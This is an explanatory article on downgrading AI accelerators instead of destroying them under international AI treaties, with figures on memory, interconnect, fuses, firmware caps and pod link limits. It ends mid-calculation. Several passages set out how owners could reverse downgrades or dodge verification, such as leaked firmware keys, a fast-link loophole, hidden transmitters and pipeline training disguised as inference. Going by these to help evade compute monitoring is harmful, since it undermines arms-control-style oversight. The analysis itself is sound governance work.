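# Downgrading AI accelerators instead of destroying them

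## What an AI accelerator is made of and what a downgrade changes

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic on which AI systems run. Building the largest systems takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive and specialised, so some proposals for an international limit on AI development begin by limiting the chips. Any such limit leaves a surplus of existing chips above the agreed number. The parties can destroy these chips, store them under monitoring, or alter them so that they do less but keep running. A deliberate alteration of this kind is a downgrade, and restoring some or all of the lost capability is a reversal.

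The choice depends largely on breakout time, the time a party needs to regain a prohibited capability once it decides to leave or break the agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose keeping existing chips running under inspection, but they list a shorter breakout time as a drawback. They estimate that if the chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. Storage preserves the hardware but lengthens breakout time less than destruction does, because a stored chip keeps its full capability. Downgrading relies on being able to remove part of that capability for long enough to matter while keeping the chip useful.

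Whether downgrading is a good bet depends on which part of the chip it alters and what that part does in training and inference, the two kinds of work that AI chips perform. Training produces a model. The chips run examples through a network of adjustable numbers called weights (billions of them in a large language model), measure the error, and change each weight slightly to reduce it, over and over. Inference uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or write a text. A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time.

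### From the die to the rack

The H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a convenient example because many rules and proposals use it as their unit. Its processor die is a piece of silicon measuring 814 square millimetres, with 80 billion transistors. Most of the computing happens in near-identical blocks that NVIDIA (2022) calls streaming multiprocessors. Each block contains four tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. The full design has 144 blocks, but every H100 on the market is already a reduced version of it. The version for large servers uses 132 blocks, and the version on a plug-in card uses 114. Chipmakers leave blocks switched off largely because a die this big seldom comes out of the factory without a flaw, and one with a few defective blocks is still worth selling.

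Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of several memory dies, sit beside the processor die. The stacks and the processor die share a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board allows. This wiring makes room for the H100's 5,120-bit memory interface. The H100's five stacks supply 80 gigabytes of memory and, in NVIDIA's current specifications, 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The design has room for a sixth stack, but a dummy fills the space, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*.

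Memory matters most in inference. If a model's 16-bit weights fill all 80 gigabytes, the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to produce one token for one user, because it has to read every weight once. The calculation, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's peak rate, so the tensor cores are idle nearly all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But every conversation in progress also takes up memory, so memory capacity then limits how many users the chip can serve.

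Training processes thousands of tokens together, so the chips do a great deal of arithmetic each time they read the weights, and the speed of the tensor cores usually limits the speed of training. But training needs more memory per weight than inference, because the chips must also hold the pending correction to each weight and, in the usual methods, a running record of past corrections.

The interposer, die and stacks make up the package, which a factory mounts on a board together with the circuits that supply its power. One chip is far too small for a large training run, so many have to be linked together. According to NVIDIA, training the language model Megatron-Turing NLG took eight weeks on 2,048 A100s, the H100's predecessor. In data-parallel training, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. After every step, they exchange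 their corrections and average them so that all the copies stay identical. A model too big for one chip has to be split across several, which then exchange intermediate results many times within each step. Large models have to be split for inference too, so fast links are of some use there as well.

Those links, called the interconnect, come in tiers. Each H100 has 18 connections of NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between accelerators, which together carry 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Inside a server, NVSwitch chips connect the accelerators and can also add up corrections in transit, so the accelerators don't have to. An H100 without NVLink would have to use PCI Express, the general-purpose connection between a processor and the rest of a computer, which carries 128 gigabytes per second, about a seventh as much.

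According to NVIDIA, its DGX H100 server has eight H100s, two conventional processors and eight network cards for traffic to other servers, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies 400 gigabits per second for each connection in the network outside the server. That is 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for one chip's NVLinks. In a reference layout from NVIDIA's *Major Components*, 127 of these servers, with 1,016 accelerators in total, occupy 38 racks. Each server is a small pod, a group of accelerators with fast links inside it and slower links to the outside. NVIDIA also designed a second level of switches to make larger pods by extending NVLink to as many as 256 H100s.

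### Counting computing power

Negotiators need a unit for what they are limiting, and the usual one comes from US export rules. Total Processing Performance (TPP) has its legal definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that administers those controls:

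TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations on their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why the datasheet rate can be used in place of 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

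For the H100 there is one trap. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for matrices with a set pattern of zeros, and NVIDIA's datasheet notes that the rate without it is half as high. The Bureau counts only the rate for dense matrices, so:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by bit length, is the same at both apart from rounding. A TPP of 15,824 is one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, in one place outside monitored facilities.

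TPP does not measure memory or links. An H100 with four of its five memory stacks removed and every NVLink severed would still have a TPP of 15,824, though it would be a poor chip for most AI work. An agreement that counted only TPP would give no credit for either change. American rules no longer rely on TPP alone, and now cover roughly the quantities that a downgrade can change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs certain sales to China, sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000 and a memory-bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and requires exporters to declare interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package.

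### Where the limit resides

The four kinds of downgrade are removing memory, disabling interconnect, switching off units with fuses, and capping speed in firmware. For an agreement, where the limit physically sits matters at least as much as what the downgrade takes away, because the location determines what someone has to do to lift the limit.

Removing HBM stacks from an accelerator reduces its memory capacity and bandwidth together but leaves the die's arithmetic rate unchanged. Each stack on an H100 provides 16 gigabytes and about 0.67 terabytes per second, so a chip with two stacks left would have 32 gigabytes and about 1.3 terabytes per second. To reverse the change, the owner must obtain HBM and attach it to the interposer, which is closer to chip manufacturing than to repair.

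Technicians can disable interconnect at almost any point along the path. They might unplug a cable, remove a network card or an NVSwitch chip, cut the wiring on the board, or ruin the contacts on the package itself. These methods can all cause the same loss of bandwidth, but some are much easier to reverse than others. A cable takes a minute to plug back in, while damage to the package may mean replacing the accelerator.

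A fuse is a one-time-programmable element on the die, typically changed permanently by a pulse of current. When the chip starts up, its circuits read the fuses and leave the blocks marked as disabled disconnected. Manufacturers commonly use fuses to disable faulty blocks, and the same method can disable working ones. With 66 of its 132 blocks disabled, an H100 at the same clock speed would have a TPP of about 7,900. But the disabled blocks remain intact on the die. Restoring them would require altering the fuses or making the chip act on a different reading of them, but not rebuilding any hardware. Downgrading a chip already in service may also be difficult, because it may have no spare fuses that anyone outside the factory can write.

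Firmware is low-level software, stored on the device, that controls how the hardware runs, including its clock speed and power draw. In a firmware downgrade, the limit is a stored setting, and such settings are common in these machines. NVIDIA lists the H100's power limit as "up to 700W (configurable)", and the firmware of the DGX H100's network cards determines which cables will work in them. Lowering a chip's speed can reduce its performance further than disabling units alone. The plug-in version of the H100 has 86 percent as many working blocks as the server version but only 76 percent of its 16-bit rate, and the rest of the gap is probably due to a lower clock speed under its 350-watt limit.

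Firmware can be overwritten, so a cap set in firmware is protected only if the device checks who wrote any new version. Devices usually do this with a digital signature, loading only firmware that the manufacturer has signed with a secret key. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, notes that some firms offer operating licences through which they can deactivate chip features remotely. It also describes a proposed licence that a chip would use up as it works, after which the chip would slow down or stop. But it warns that manufacturers do not typically design these mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and under a treaty the chips' owner may be a state with both. Scher and colleagues point out that the owner could also prevent a cap from being applied by declining to install the update.

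The families overlap. Someone could disable NVLink by pulling a part, blowing a fuse or changing a setting, and the chip might perform the same whichever method they used. "NVLink disabled" in a treaty annex would therefore cover anything from a severed connection to a line in a configuration file.

### Three tests for a downgrade

The tests for any of these alterations are how much capability it removes, how much time and money it would take to reverse, and whether an inspector can confirm the chip's state.

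A downgrade can affect training and inference by different amounts. An agreement meant to stop large training runs while leaving existing AI services in operation needs a limit that hurts training and mostly spares inference, and TPP alone does not show whether a given downgrade does that. A party with enough downgraded chips may also be able to make up for the performance each has lost, if the links between them allow it.

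The effort needed to reverse a downgrade depends on whether the work must be repeated for each chip, which an average per chip doesn't show. If a repair takes an hour, a hundred workbenches running around the clock would restore 100,000 chips in about six weeks, which is slow enough for other governments to notice and perhaps act. Obtaining a leaked signing key or finding a flaw in the signature check may take years of effort, but either would then unlock every chip with the same firmware with almost no further work.

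The Bureau's 2026 rule offers an existing model for inspection, although it covers new chips being exported from the United States rather than chips in service. It requires an independent laboratory to confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared, and it lets the laboratory choose a sample to test. These tests measure how a chip performs at the time, but they cannot by themselves distinguish a blown fuse from a setting that the owner could change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors therefore also need evidence of where the limit is implemented. Looking at the hardware is of limited help, because even an intact H100 package contains six blocks in the positions for memory stacks, and one of them is a dummy.

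## What treaty drafts and governance papers say about limiting chips

The most detailed treaty text on AI chips is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Coalition Technical Body works out the technical rules, which either government can veto. Article V brings existing chips into declared sites, and Article VII governs what their owners may do with them there.

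The fourth paragraph of Article VII is the closest the draft comes to a downgrade. It says the technical body may restrict the bandwidth and latency between chips, their operating speed, their memory bandwidth, and the numerical precision of their calculations. The limits on links, speed and memory bandwidth are meant to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. The limit on precision is meant to separate AI from other work, since AI mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer while many scientific simulations need 64. The list omits memory capacity, but it is open-ended, so the technical body could add it.

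The restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose are operating conditions for a site that already has inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters. The paragraph describing them contains no numbers and prescribes no mechanism. Their example is a data centre with slow network cables, which any technician could replace. The technical body could also tighten or relax a restriction as training methods change, so an irreversible limit would be inconvenient. If the available methods cannot verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

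### Whether a downgraded chip would escape monitoring

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a combined TPP above 253,184) or more memory (above 1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. One network connection in NVIDIA's SuperPOD carries 400 gigabits per second, 16 times the threshold.

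Any one of these conditions is enough, so cutting every link between chips in the same building makes no difference. Exceeding either the capacity or the memory threshold is also enough, so a downgrade has to reduce both before an owner can keep more chips outside monitoring. The table applies the definition to altered H100s, assuming inspectors accept the altered figures.

| Alteration to each H100 | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory per chip | Most chips allowed unmonitored in one place |
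|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80 GB | 16 |
| All links cut | 1 | 80 GB | 16 |
| Half of the computing blocks disabled | 0.5 | 80 GB | 16 |
| Four of five memory stacks removed | 1 | 16 GB | 16 |
| Half of the blocks disabled, three stacks removed | 0.5 | 32 GB | 32 |
| Four-fifths of the blocks disabled, four stacks removed | 0.2 | 16 GB | 80 |

Even the harshest of these alterations raises the allowance only to 80 chips. For the 1,016 accelerators in NVIDIA's reference layout to fall outside the definition, each would have to drop to 1.6 percent of an H100's capacity and about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, though a single memory stack holds 16 gigabytes. Article V forbids breaking up a covered cluster to take it out of the definition, so an owner could not spread the chips over many small sites instead.

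The assumption behind the table may also be too generous. In their notes, Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of chips above the threshold that "could be configured" for training or running AI, which would seem to include a chip with a firmware cap that its owner can lift. The seventh paragraph of Article V is stricter, counting broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. A working H100 with half its blocks disabled would presumably count as a whole one too. The same paragraph bans the salvage or resale of parts without authorisation, so a workshop that removed memory stacks could not sell them without permission. Any agreement on downgrading would probably need a similar ban, because an owner would need loose stacks to reverse the removal.

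*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which require a licence above a certain computing speed. Andrea Miotti and colleagues set the threshold at 10¹⁷ operations per second and Anthony Aguirre sets it at 10¹⁸, roughly the speeds of 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Disabling half the blocks in a cluster of 200 H100s would bring it just under the lower threshold. A downgrade could therefore remove the need for a licence, even under a proposal that doesn't mention downgrading, if the regulator accepted the reduced speed as the real one.

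### Keeping chips or destroying them

Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips but rejected the idea. They expect monitoring to work, so they doubt that the longer breakout time from destruction is worth losing every service the chips provide. Continued use also gives governments a reason to join the agreement, since members may run AI chips under supervision while non-members would struggle to buy any. This approach relies heavily on monitoring. They think on-chip mechanisms that can withstand a competent state need another two to five years of development, and until then they would rely on inspectors with physical access.

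The argument for destroying chips is that destruction is easier to check than how chips are used. Two rival governments could each agree to destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached some level of capability. Inspectors would have to count the chips and watch them being crushed, but would not have to work out what the surviving chips were computing. Under a monitoring regime, they would have to do that for as long as the agreement lasted. Downgrading is somewhere in between, because inspectors would have to count the chips and keep checking that nobody had reversed the alteration, but might not need to know what each chip was doing.

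An accurate count matters more as the cut gets deeper. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, or about 5 percent. If a country with 100 chips hides 5 and destroys 90 percent of the 95 it declares, it keeps 14.5 chips instead of the intended 10. Removing 90 percent of each declared chip's capability would leave the same total capability, about a third of it in the 5 hidden chips.

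Nuclear arms reduction treaties are an obvious model for an agreement to limit chips, but chips have more civilian value than warheads. A warhead beyond what deterrence requires has no economic use unless it contains highly enriched uranium that a plant can dilute into reactor fuel. Even an old chip can do useful civilian work, which is lost if the chip is destroyed. The economic case for altering chips instead of destroying them is therefore stronger the more useful work they can still do afterwards.

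### Limits on links and the fixed set

Limits on the links between chips are fairly common in the literature. Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on bandwidth or latency in five of the eight proposals they reviewed, and limits on operation rate or precision in two. Scher is the lead author of both proposals that limit operation rate or precision, so that idea has had little independent support. For comparison, seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and four include some form of kill switch.

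These counts are only a rough guide to what people favour. Koopmanschap and Barten count a proposal under a category if it includes at least one policy of that kind, even if the support for it is lukewarm. They classify methods of enforcement and verification, so a limit that a paper treats as a rule may not be counted. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is in neither row, although it lists a data centre exceeding an agreed networking limit among the violations inspectors should detect.

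The best-known design for limiting links between chips is the fixed set, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues discussed in a 2024 paper for RAND. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a predefined pod of chips whose communication with anything outside is severely limited. The owner can use each pod fully but would struggle to combine several for a large training run.

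In the original version, the manufacturer decides which chips belong together. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapt the idea to the wiring of a data centre. They would connect groups of chips, called pods, with a network fast enough to carry the text going into and out of a model, but too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. They want a large training run to take about 100 times as long as on a fast network, and suggest that pods of around a hundred chips might achieve this. Limiting the wiring is more practical than the original version for chips that are already installed, but it is also easier to reverse.

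Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, see networking limits as a way to soften the trade-offs of denying a buyer chips altogether, but warn that these limits could slow unrelated work.

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed set would remain effective against low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect modest benefits in the near term and increasingly doubtful ones later. They note that work at Google DeepMind cut the communication needed for large-scale training by two orders of magnitude, and that a developer could split a run into pieces that each obey the limit. By contrast, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) presents the fixed set as a countermeasure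 to distributed training, because the limit blocks the traffic between groups of chips that DiLoCo, a low-communication method, depends on.

Both views could be right, depending on the link speed. A pod that could send out only a little text at a time would be too slow to share the updates DiLoCo needs, but a good office internet connection might be fast enough. The limit has to be low enough to stop compressed training updates and high enough to serve a model's users. Inspectors would also need a way to verify that the traffic leaving a pod was text.

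### Chips without built-in controls

Most plans for chips that enforce such rules themselves depend on hardware that today's chips lack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a future AI chip with a second processor beside it, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" could report on the chip's work or block some of it. Aarne and Petrie recognise that many recent chips would lack a guarantee processor, and that owners could use those chips to break the rules.

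Aarne and Petrie propose starting with a census based on chipmakers' records. Owners would then register their chips, and inspectors would make random visits to confirm that nobody had assembled them into a powerful unregistered cluster. Some fraction of the chips could "hopefully" be sent back and retrofitted with the missing hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover nearly all the chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of them, but they doubt that it could ever prove that a government has no secret data centre.

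Unlike a downgrade, a retrofit adds a control and leaves the chip's capability intact. The practical burden is similar, though, because technicians have to handle every chip in both cases. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years once secure mechanisms exist, if governments are already tracking the chips.

A firmware update would avoid the recall. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed an update that disables a chip unless it holds a current licence from a regulator. Petrie thought existing chips might support this within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. The same method could presumably slow a chip instead of disabling it. All of these timetables are uncertain, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the hardware mechanisms in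 policy proposals "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

### Limited use and conversion

In all of these plans for data-centre chips, some authority keeps track of the chips after limiting them. Koopmanschap and Barten list bandwidth and rate limits among the measures that keep monitored facilities from breaking the rules. Under conversion, by contrast, technicians would alter a chip, inspectors would confirm the alteration, and the owner could then use the chip without further monitoring.

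The alteration would have to be far stronger in that case, because after a conversion the owner may have years to work on the chip in a well-equipped laboratory. In a monitored hall, an owner who reconnects a cable risks detection within hours, so the limit only has to hold until inspectors can respond. A conversion would have to be close to irreversible, and the chips would have to stay harmless even if someone gathered thousands of them in one place. The advantage would be fewer sites to inspect and less intrusion into ordinary businesses.

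Articles V and VII of the draft agreement don't include this kind of conversion, and neither do the policy categories that Koopmanschap and Barten drew from the eight proposals. In their scheme, inspectors who find hidden chips either place them under monitoring or dismantle them. Someone may have proposed conversion elsewhere, since Koopmanschap and Barten excluded papers that introduce only one policy, and a conversion proposal could easily be in such a paper.

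Two proposals come close to conversion, but both would have manufacturers design limits into new chips, whereas conversion would impose them on finished data-centre chips that were not designed to have them. The subtitle of the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" from American export controls, so a chip with a built-in limit would be treated more leniently. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips from oversight, as long as governments made reasonable efforts to limit their usefulness in large clusters and to prevent stockpiling. In a footnote they suggest a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, which would make most consumer chips more like games consoles, on which it is hard to run arbitrary software.

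One provision of the draft agreement could lead to downgrading. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice, during which the coalition may take steps to ensure that the country does not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Those steps might include downgrading its chips. After withdrawal, the downgraded chips would no longer be monitored, and the government holding them would have a strong motive to restore them.

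## What calculation says each limit would do to training and inference

Scher and colleagues set no figures for their draft's limits on memory bandwidth, links, speed and precision, but published specifications are enough for a rough estimate of their effects. Slowing the links between groups of chips looks like the best option. Removing memory looks like a poor way to stop training, because it slows inference far more than it slows training.

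### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The effect of slower memory depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each piece of data it reads. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines this ratio, the arithmetic intensity, as operations per byte moved. Intensity times memory bandwidth gives the fastest rate at which the memory can keep the chip supplied with work. The chip can't exceed its own peak rate either, so the lower of the two figures is the bound. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, the manual for a program that analyses AI software, puts it in one line:

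attainable speed = min(arithmetic intensity × peak memory bandwidth, peak speed)

Engineers call this bound a roofline because its graph rises in a straight line and then runs flat. For an H100, the line flattens at 989 teraFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 operations per byte. Below that intensity the tensor cores wait for data, and above it faster memory would not help.

A chip running a language model spends most of its time multiplying a batch of tokens by a matrix of weights. For each 16-bit weight, the chip reads two bytes and performs two operations per token, so the intensity, in operations per byte, is roughly the number of tokens in the batch. When an H100 writes text for one user, the intensity is about 1 and the chip runs at a third of one percent of its peak. Training has a much higher intensity. In the textbook's example, 128 chips share a batch of 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each,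 so each chip processes about 16,000 tokens.

The two phases of inference also differ in intensity. The model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes its answer (decoding). Prefill handles all the prompt's tokens at once, so its intensity is near or beyond the corner, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), while decoding for one user performs one or two operations per byte. This gap matters more on newer chips because, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) notes, arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, which pushes the corner towards higher intensities.

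### An H100 with two memory stacks left

Suppose an H100 lost three of its five memory stacks, leaving aside whether anyone could remove them from a finished package. It would keep 32 of its 80 gigabytes of memory and 1.34 of its 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, but all of its arithmetic speed. The corner of the roofline, which is the number of operations a workload must do per byte of memory traffic to use that full speed, would therefore rise from 295 to about 738.

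*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives a formula for the least time in which a chip can write one token for one user:

time per token = (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ peak memory bandwidth

The KV cache stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that the chip does not have to recalculate them. For a model with 8 billion weights (about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits) and a short conversation, the time per token rises from 4.8 milliseconds to 12, so the user gets at most 84 tokens per second instead of 210. Real chips are slower in both cases.

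Larger models also need more chips just to hold the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, the numbers are:

| Storage per weight | Size of the weights | Intact H100s needed | Two-stack H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 5 |
| 8 bits | 70 GB | 1 | 3 |
| 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, two intact chips and five altered ones have the same total memory (160 gigabytes) and the same total bandwidth (6.7 terabytes per second). In theory the two sets generate text equally fast, so an operator needs 2.5 times as many chips after the alteration to get the same speed. The operator would probably use eight altered chips, however, because the parts of each layer divide more evenly among eight than among five.

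Serving many users at once raises the intensity, but probably not enough to make up for the loss. After loading the 16-bit weights, either group of chips has 20 gigabytes free. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a typical model of this size, needs about a third of a megabyte of cache per token, so the free memory holds about 15 conversations of 4,000 tokens. The intensity is therefore at most 15, while even the intact chip needs 295.

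More memory would not fully solve this, because the chip has to read every user's cache as well as the weights. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calculates that when users do not share a cache, intensity approaches a ceiling no matter how many users the chip serves. For the models and chips in that analysis, the ceiling was 5 to 22 times too low to reach the corner, and only conversations shorter than about 200 tokens would have reached it. Losing 60 percent of the bandwidth should therefore reduce an inference service's output by close to 60 percent.

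Owners could recover some of this loss by storing weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data the chip must read to a quarter, which more than offsets the lost bandwidth but usually reduces quality somewhat. Owners of intact chips can do the same, so the altered chip remains at a disadvantage.

### Why training suffers less from lost memory

With 16,000 tokens per chip and a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, the textbook's full formula for a matrix multiplication gives about 3,300 operations per byte. That is more than four times what the two-stack chip needs to run at its peak, so the large multiplications in training should hardly slow down. Some other steps would slow down, such as updating the weights, which takes little arithmetic per byte.

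The loss of memory capacity causes more difficulty. A common training method uses 16 bytes for each weight and its corrections. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, not counting working space, which takes 14 intact chips or 35 altered ones. A developer with thousands of chips has many times that much memory, but each copy of the model has to be spread over more chips, so the links between them carry more data.

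The only recent check on these estimates is a simulation, which supports them only in part. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) modelled an A100 running matrix multiplications typical of prefill and of decoding, and cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level. They did not simulate training, but prefill resembles the first half of a training step, in which the chips run the examples through the model.

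| Resource cut to one-eighth | Loss in prefill | Loss in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the connection to memory | 34% | 51% |
| Clock speed of the memory | 60% | 68% |
| Size of the on-die cache | 80% | 3% |
| Rate at which the cache responds | 66% | 19% |
| Speed of access to the cache (delay increased eightfold) | 3% | 80% |

Both cuts to memory bandwidth hurt decoding more, as the roofline predicts, but the difference is small. If memory bandwidth alone determined decoding speed, cutting it to an eighth would have reduced that speed by 88 percent, but the simulated chip lost only 51 percent. The simple bound may therefore overstate the damage to inference, and it can't give a precise figure.

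The cache results may be more useful to an agreement. The cache is a small, fast store on the processor die. A chip breaks a large multiplication into tiles, and its computing blocks repeatedly take much of the same data from the cache. With a smaller cache, the chip has to fetch data from the slower memory more often. This would slow training-like work but barely affect decoding, the step that writes text, because decoding reuses very little data. Long prompts would take longer to read, though. Ma and colleagues designed their limits as switches for future chips, but chipmakers already sell parts with some of the cache disabled. According to NVIDIA, the H100's die has 60 megabytes of cache, of which the product uses 50.

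### A slow link around 128 chips

The draft agreement's limits on links have a more detailed calculation behind them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow the connection between pods would have to be to stop them from training a model together. They use the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-weight model that Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s, each holding a full copy of the model.

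At two bytes per weight, the corrections that a pod exchanges after each training step come to about 810 gigabytes in each direction (Scher and Thiergart give 812). A step took about 6.2 seconds, so to keep up, the pod needs:

812 GB ÷ 6.2 s = 131 GB/s in each direction

A modern data centre can easily handle this exchange. If each of the 128 chips has a 400-gigabit network connection, the pod can send 6,400 gigabytes per second, and the exchange uses about 2 percent of that capacity. A network a tenth as fast would still finish the exchange in under 1.5 seconds, so a moderate cut in network speed would barely slow this kind of training.

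Inference needs far less bandwidth than training, because only text has to enter and leave the pod. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At the same rate per chip, 128 chips could read 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, per second. Writing text is slower and needs about 17 kilobytes per second. As a check, Scher and Thiergart also calculated how fast tokens entered a pod during training and got 45 kilobytes per second. Even using the highest of these figures, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

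Developers can shrink that ratio by compressing the corrections or by letting each pod train for several steps before an exchange. The general formula, in which parameters are the model's weights, is:

bandwidth = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (compression × steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

Scher and Thiergart assume a 100-fold saving from compression and another 100-fold saving from exchanging every 100 steps, based on experiments that mostly used much smaller models. They recognise that multiplying the two is rough. Each pod would then send 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds:

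812 GB ÷ (100 × 100 × 6.2 s) = 13.1 MB/s

The pod needs about 105 megabits per second for compressed training, a speed many homes have. The suggested limit is 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second, in each direction. That is about 1.5 times what the pod needs for text and about a hundredth of what it needs for compressed training. An exchange that should take about ten minutes would take 18 hours, and the chips would be mostly idle during that time.

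### How far the link limit holds

Training a smaller model does not avoid the bandwidth limit. It has fewer corrections to send, but each step also finishes sooner, so the required bandwidth stays about the same for a given pod and batch. If a speed cap on the chips doubles the length of a step, the pod needs only half the bandwidth, so adding a speed cap to a tight link limit slows training less than one might expect.

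Small models are a bigger problem for inference. With an 8-billion-weight model, the same pod could read about 50 times as many tokens per second, which would require roughly 4.3 megabytes per second, far above the limit. Scher and Thiergart think text could probably be compressed to less than one bit per token, but even one bit per token would require about twice the limit. A smaller pod is a better solution, since a model of that size fits on a single chip. Setting the same limit for every pod in a data centre would therefore be a mistake, and Scher and Thiergart would set each pod's limit according to its declared work.

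A more basic problem is that a single pod could reach the proposed training limit without sending anything to another pod. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak rate, would need two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which their ban on training begins. At the same rate, a pod of 128 would take about three months. A pod of this size is small enough to prevent another Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly 40 times as much computing, but too large to enforce the threshold in the draft agreement. Shrinking the pod to 16 chips would fix that but make inference less efficient for very large models, which run more efficiently on more chips. Scher and Thiergart note that even eight H100s cannot hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits.

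As a side effect, the limit of 125 kilobytes per second would make loading the 812-gigabyte model into the pod take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that allows the normal speed occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours, and otherwise holds the link at the low speed. Inspectors or cameras could monitor the switch's position.

But the switch also creates a loophole, because at 400 gigabits per second a full set of corrections could leave the pod in the same 16 seconds it takes to load the model. A developer who could make training work with one exchange every two days would not need the slow link. That would mean almost 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 100 in the calculation. Allowing the high speed only for incoming data would be safer, since loading a model doesn't require any data to leave the pod. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of the switch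 to later work.

Scher and Thiergart also warn that a hidden transmitter sending 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough to bring a pod into a distributed run. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

### Splitting the model by layers

All of this assumes that each pod holds a complete copy of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each pod holds only some of the layers. Each token's intermediate result, a long list of numbers, passes from one pod to the next, and a correction signal of the same size later comes back. The pods don't have to exchange corrections for all the weights, so this method could work over a slower link.

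Scher and Thiergart test this with a developer who claims to run inference on 128 separate pods but is secretly training one very deep model across all of them. They assume an unusually short list of 5,000 numbers per token, which favours the cheat (Llama's has 16,384). At two bytes per number, each token takes 10,000 bytes, so:

125,000 bytes per second ÷ 10,000 bytes per token = 12.5 tokens per second

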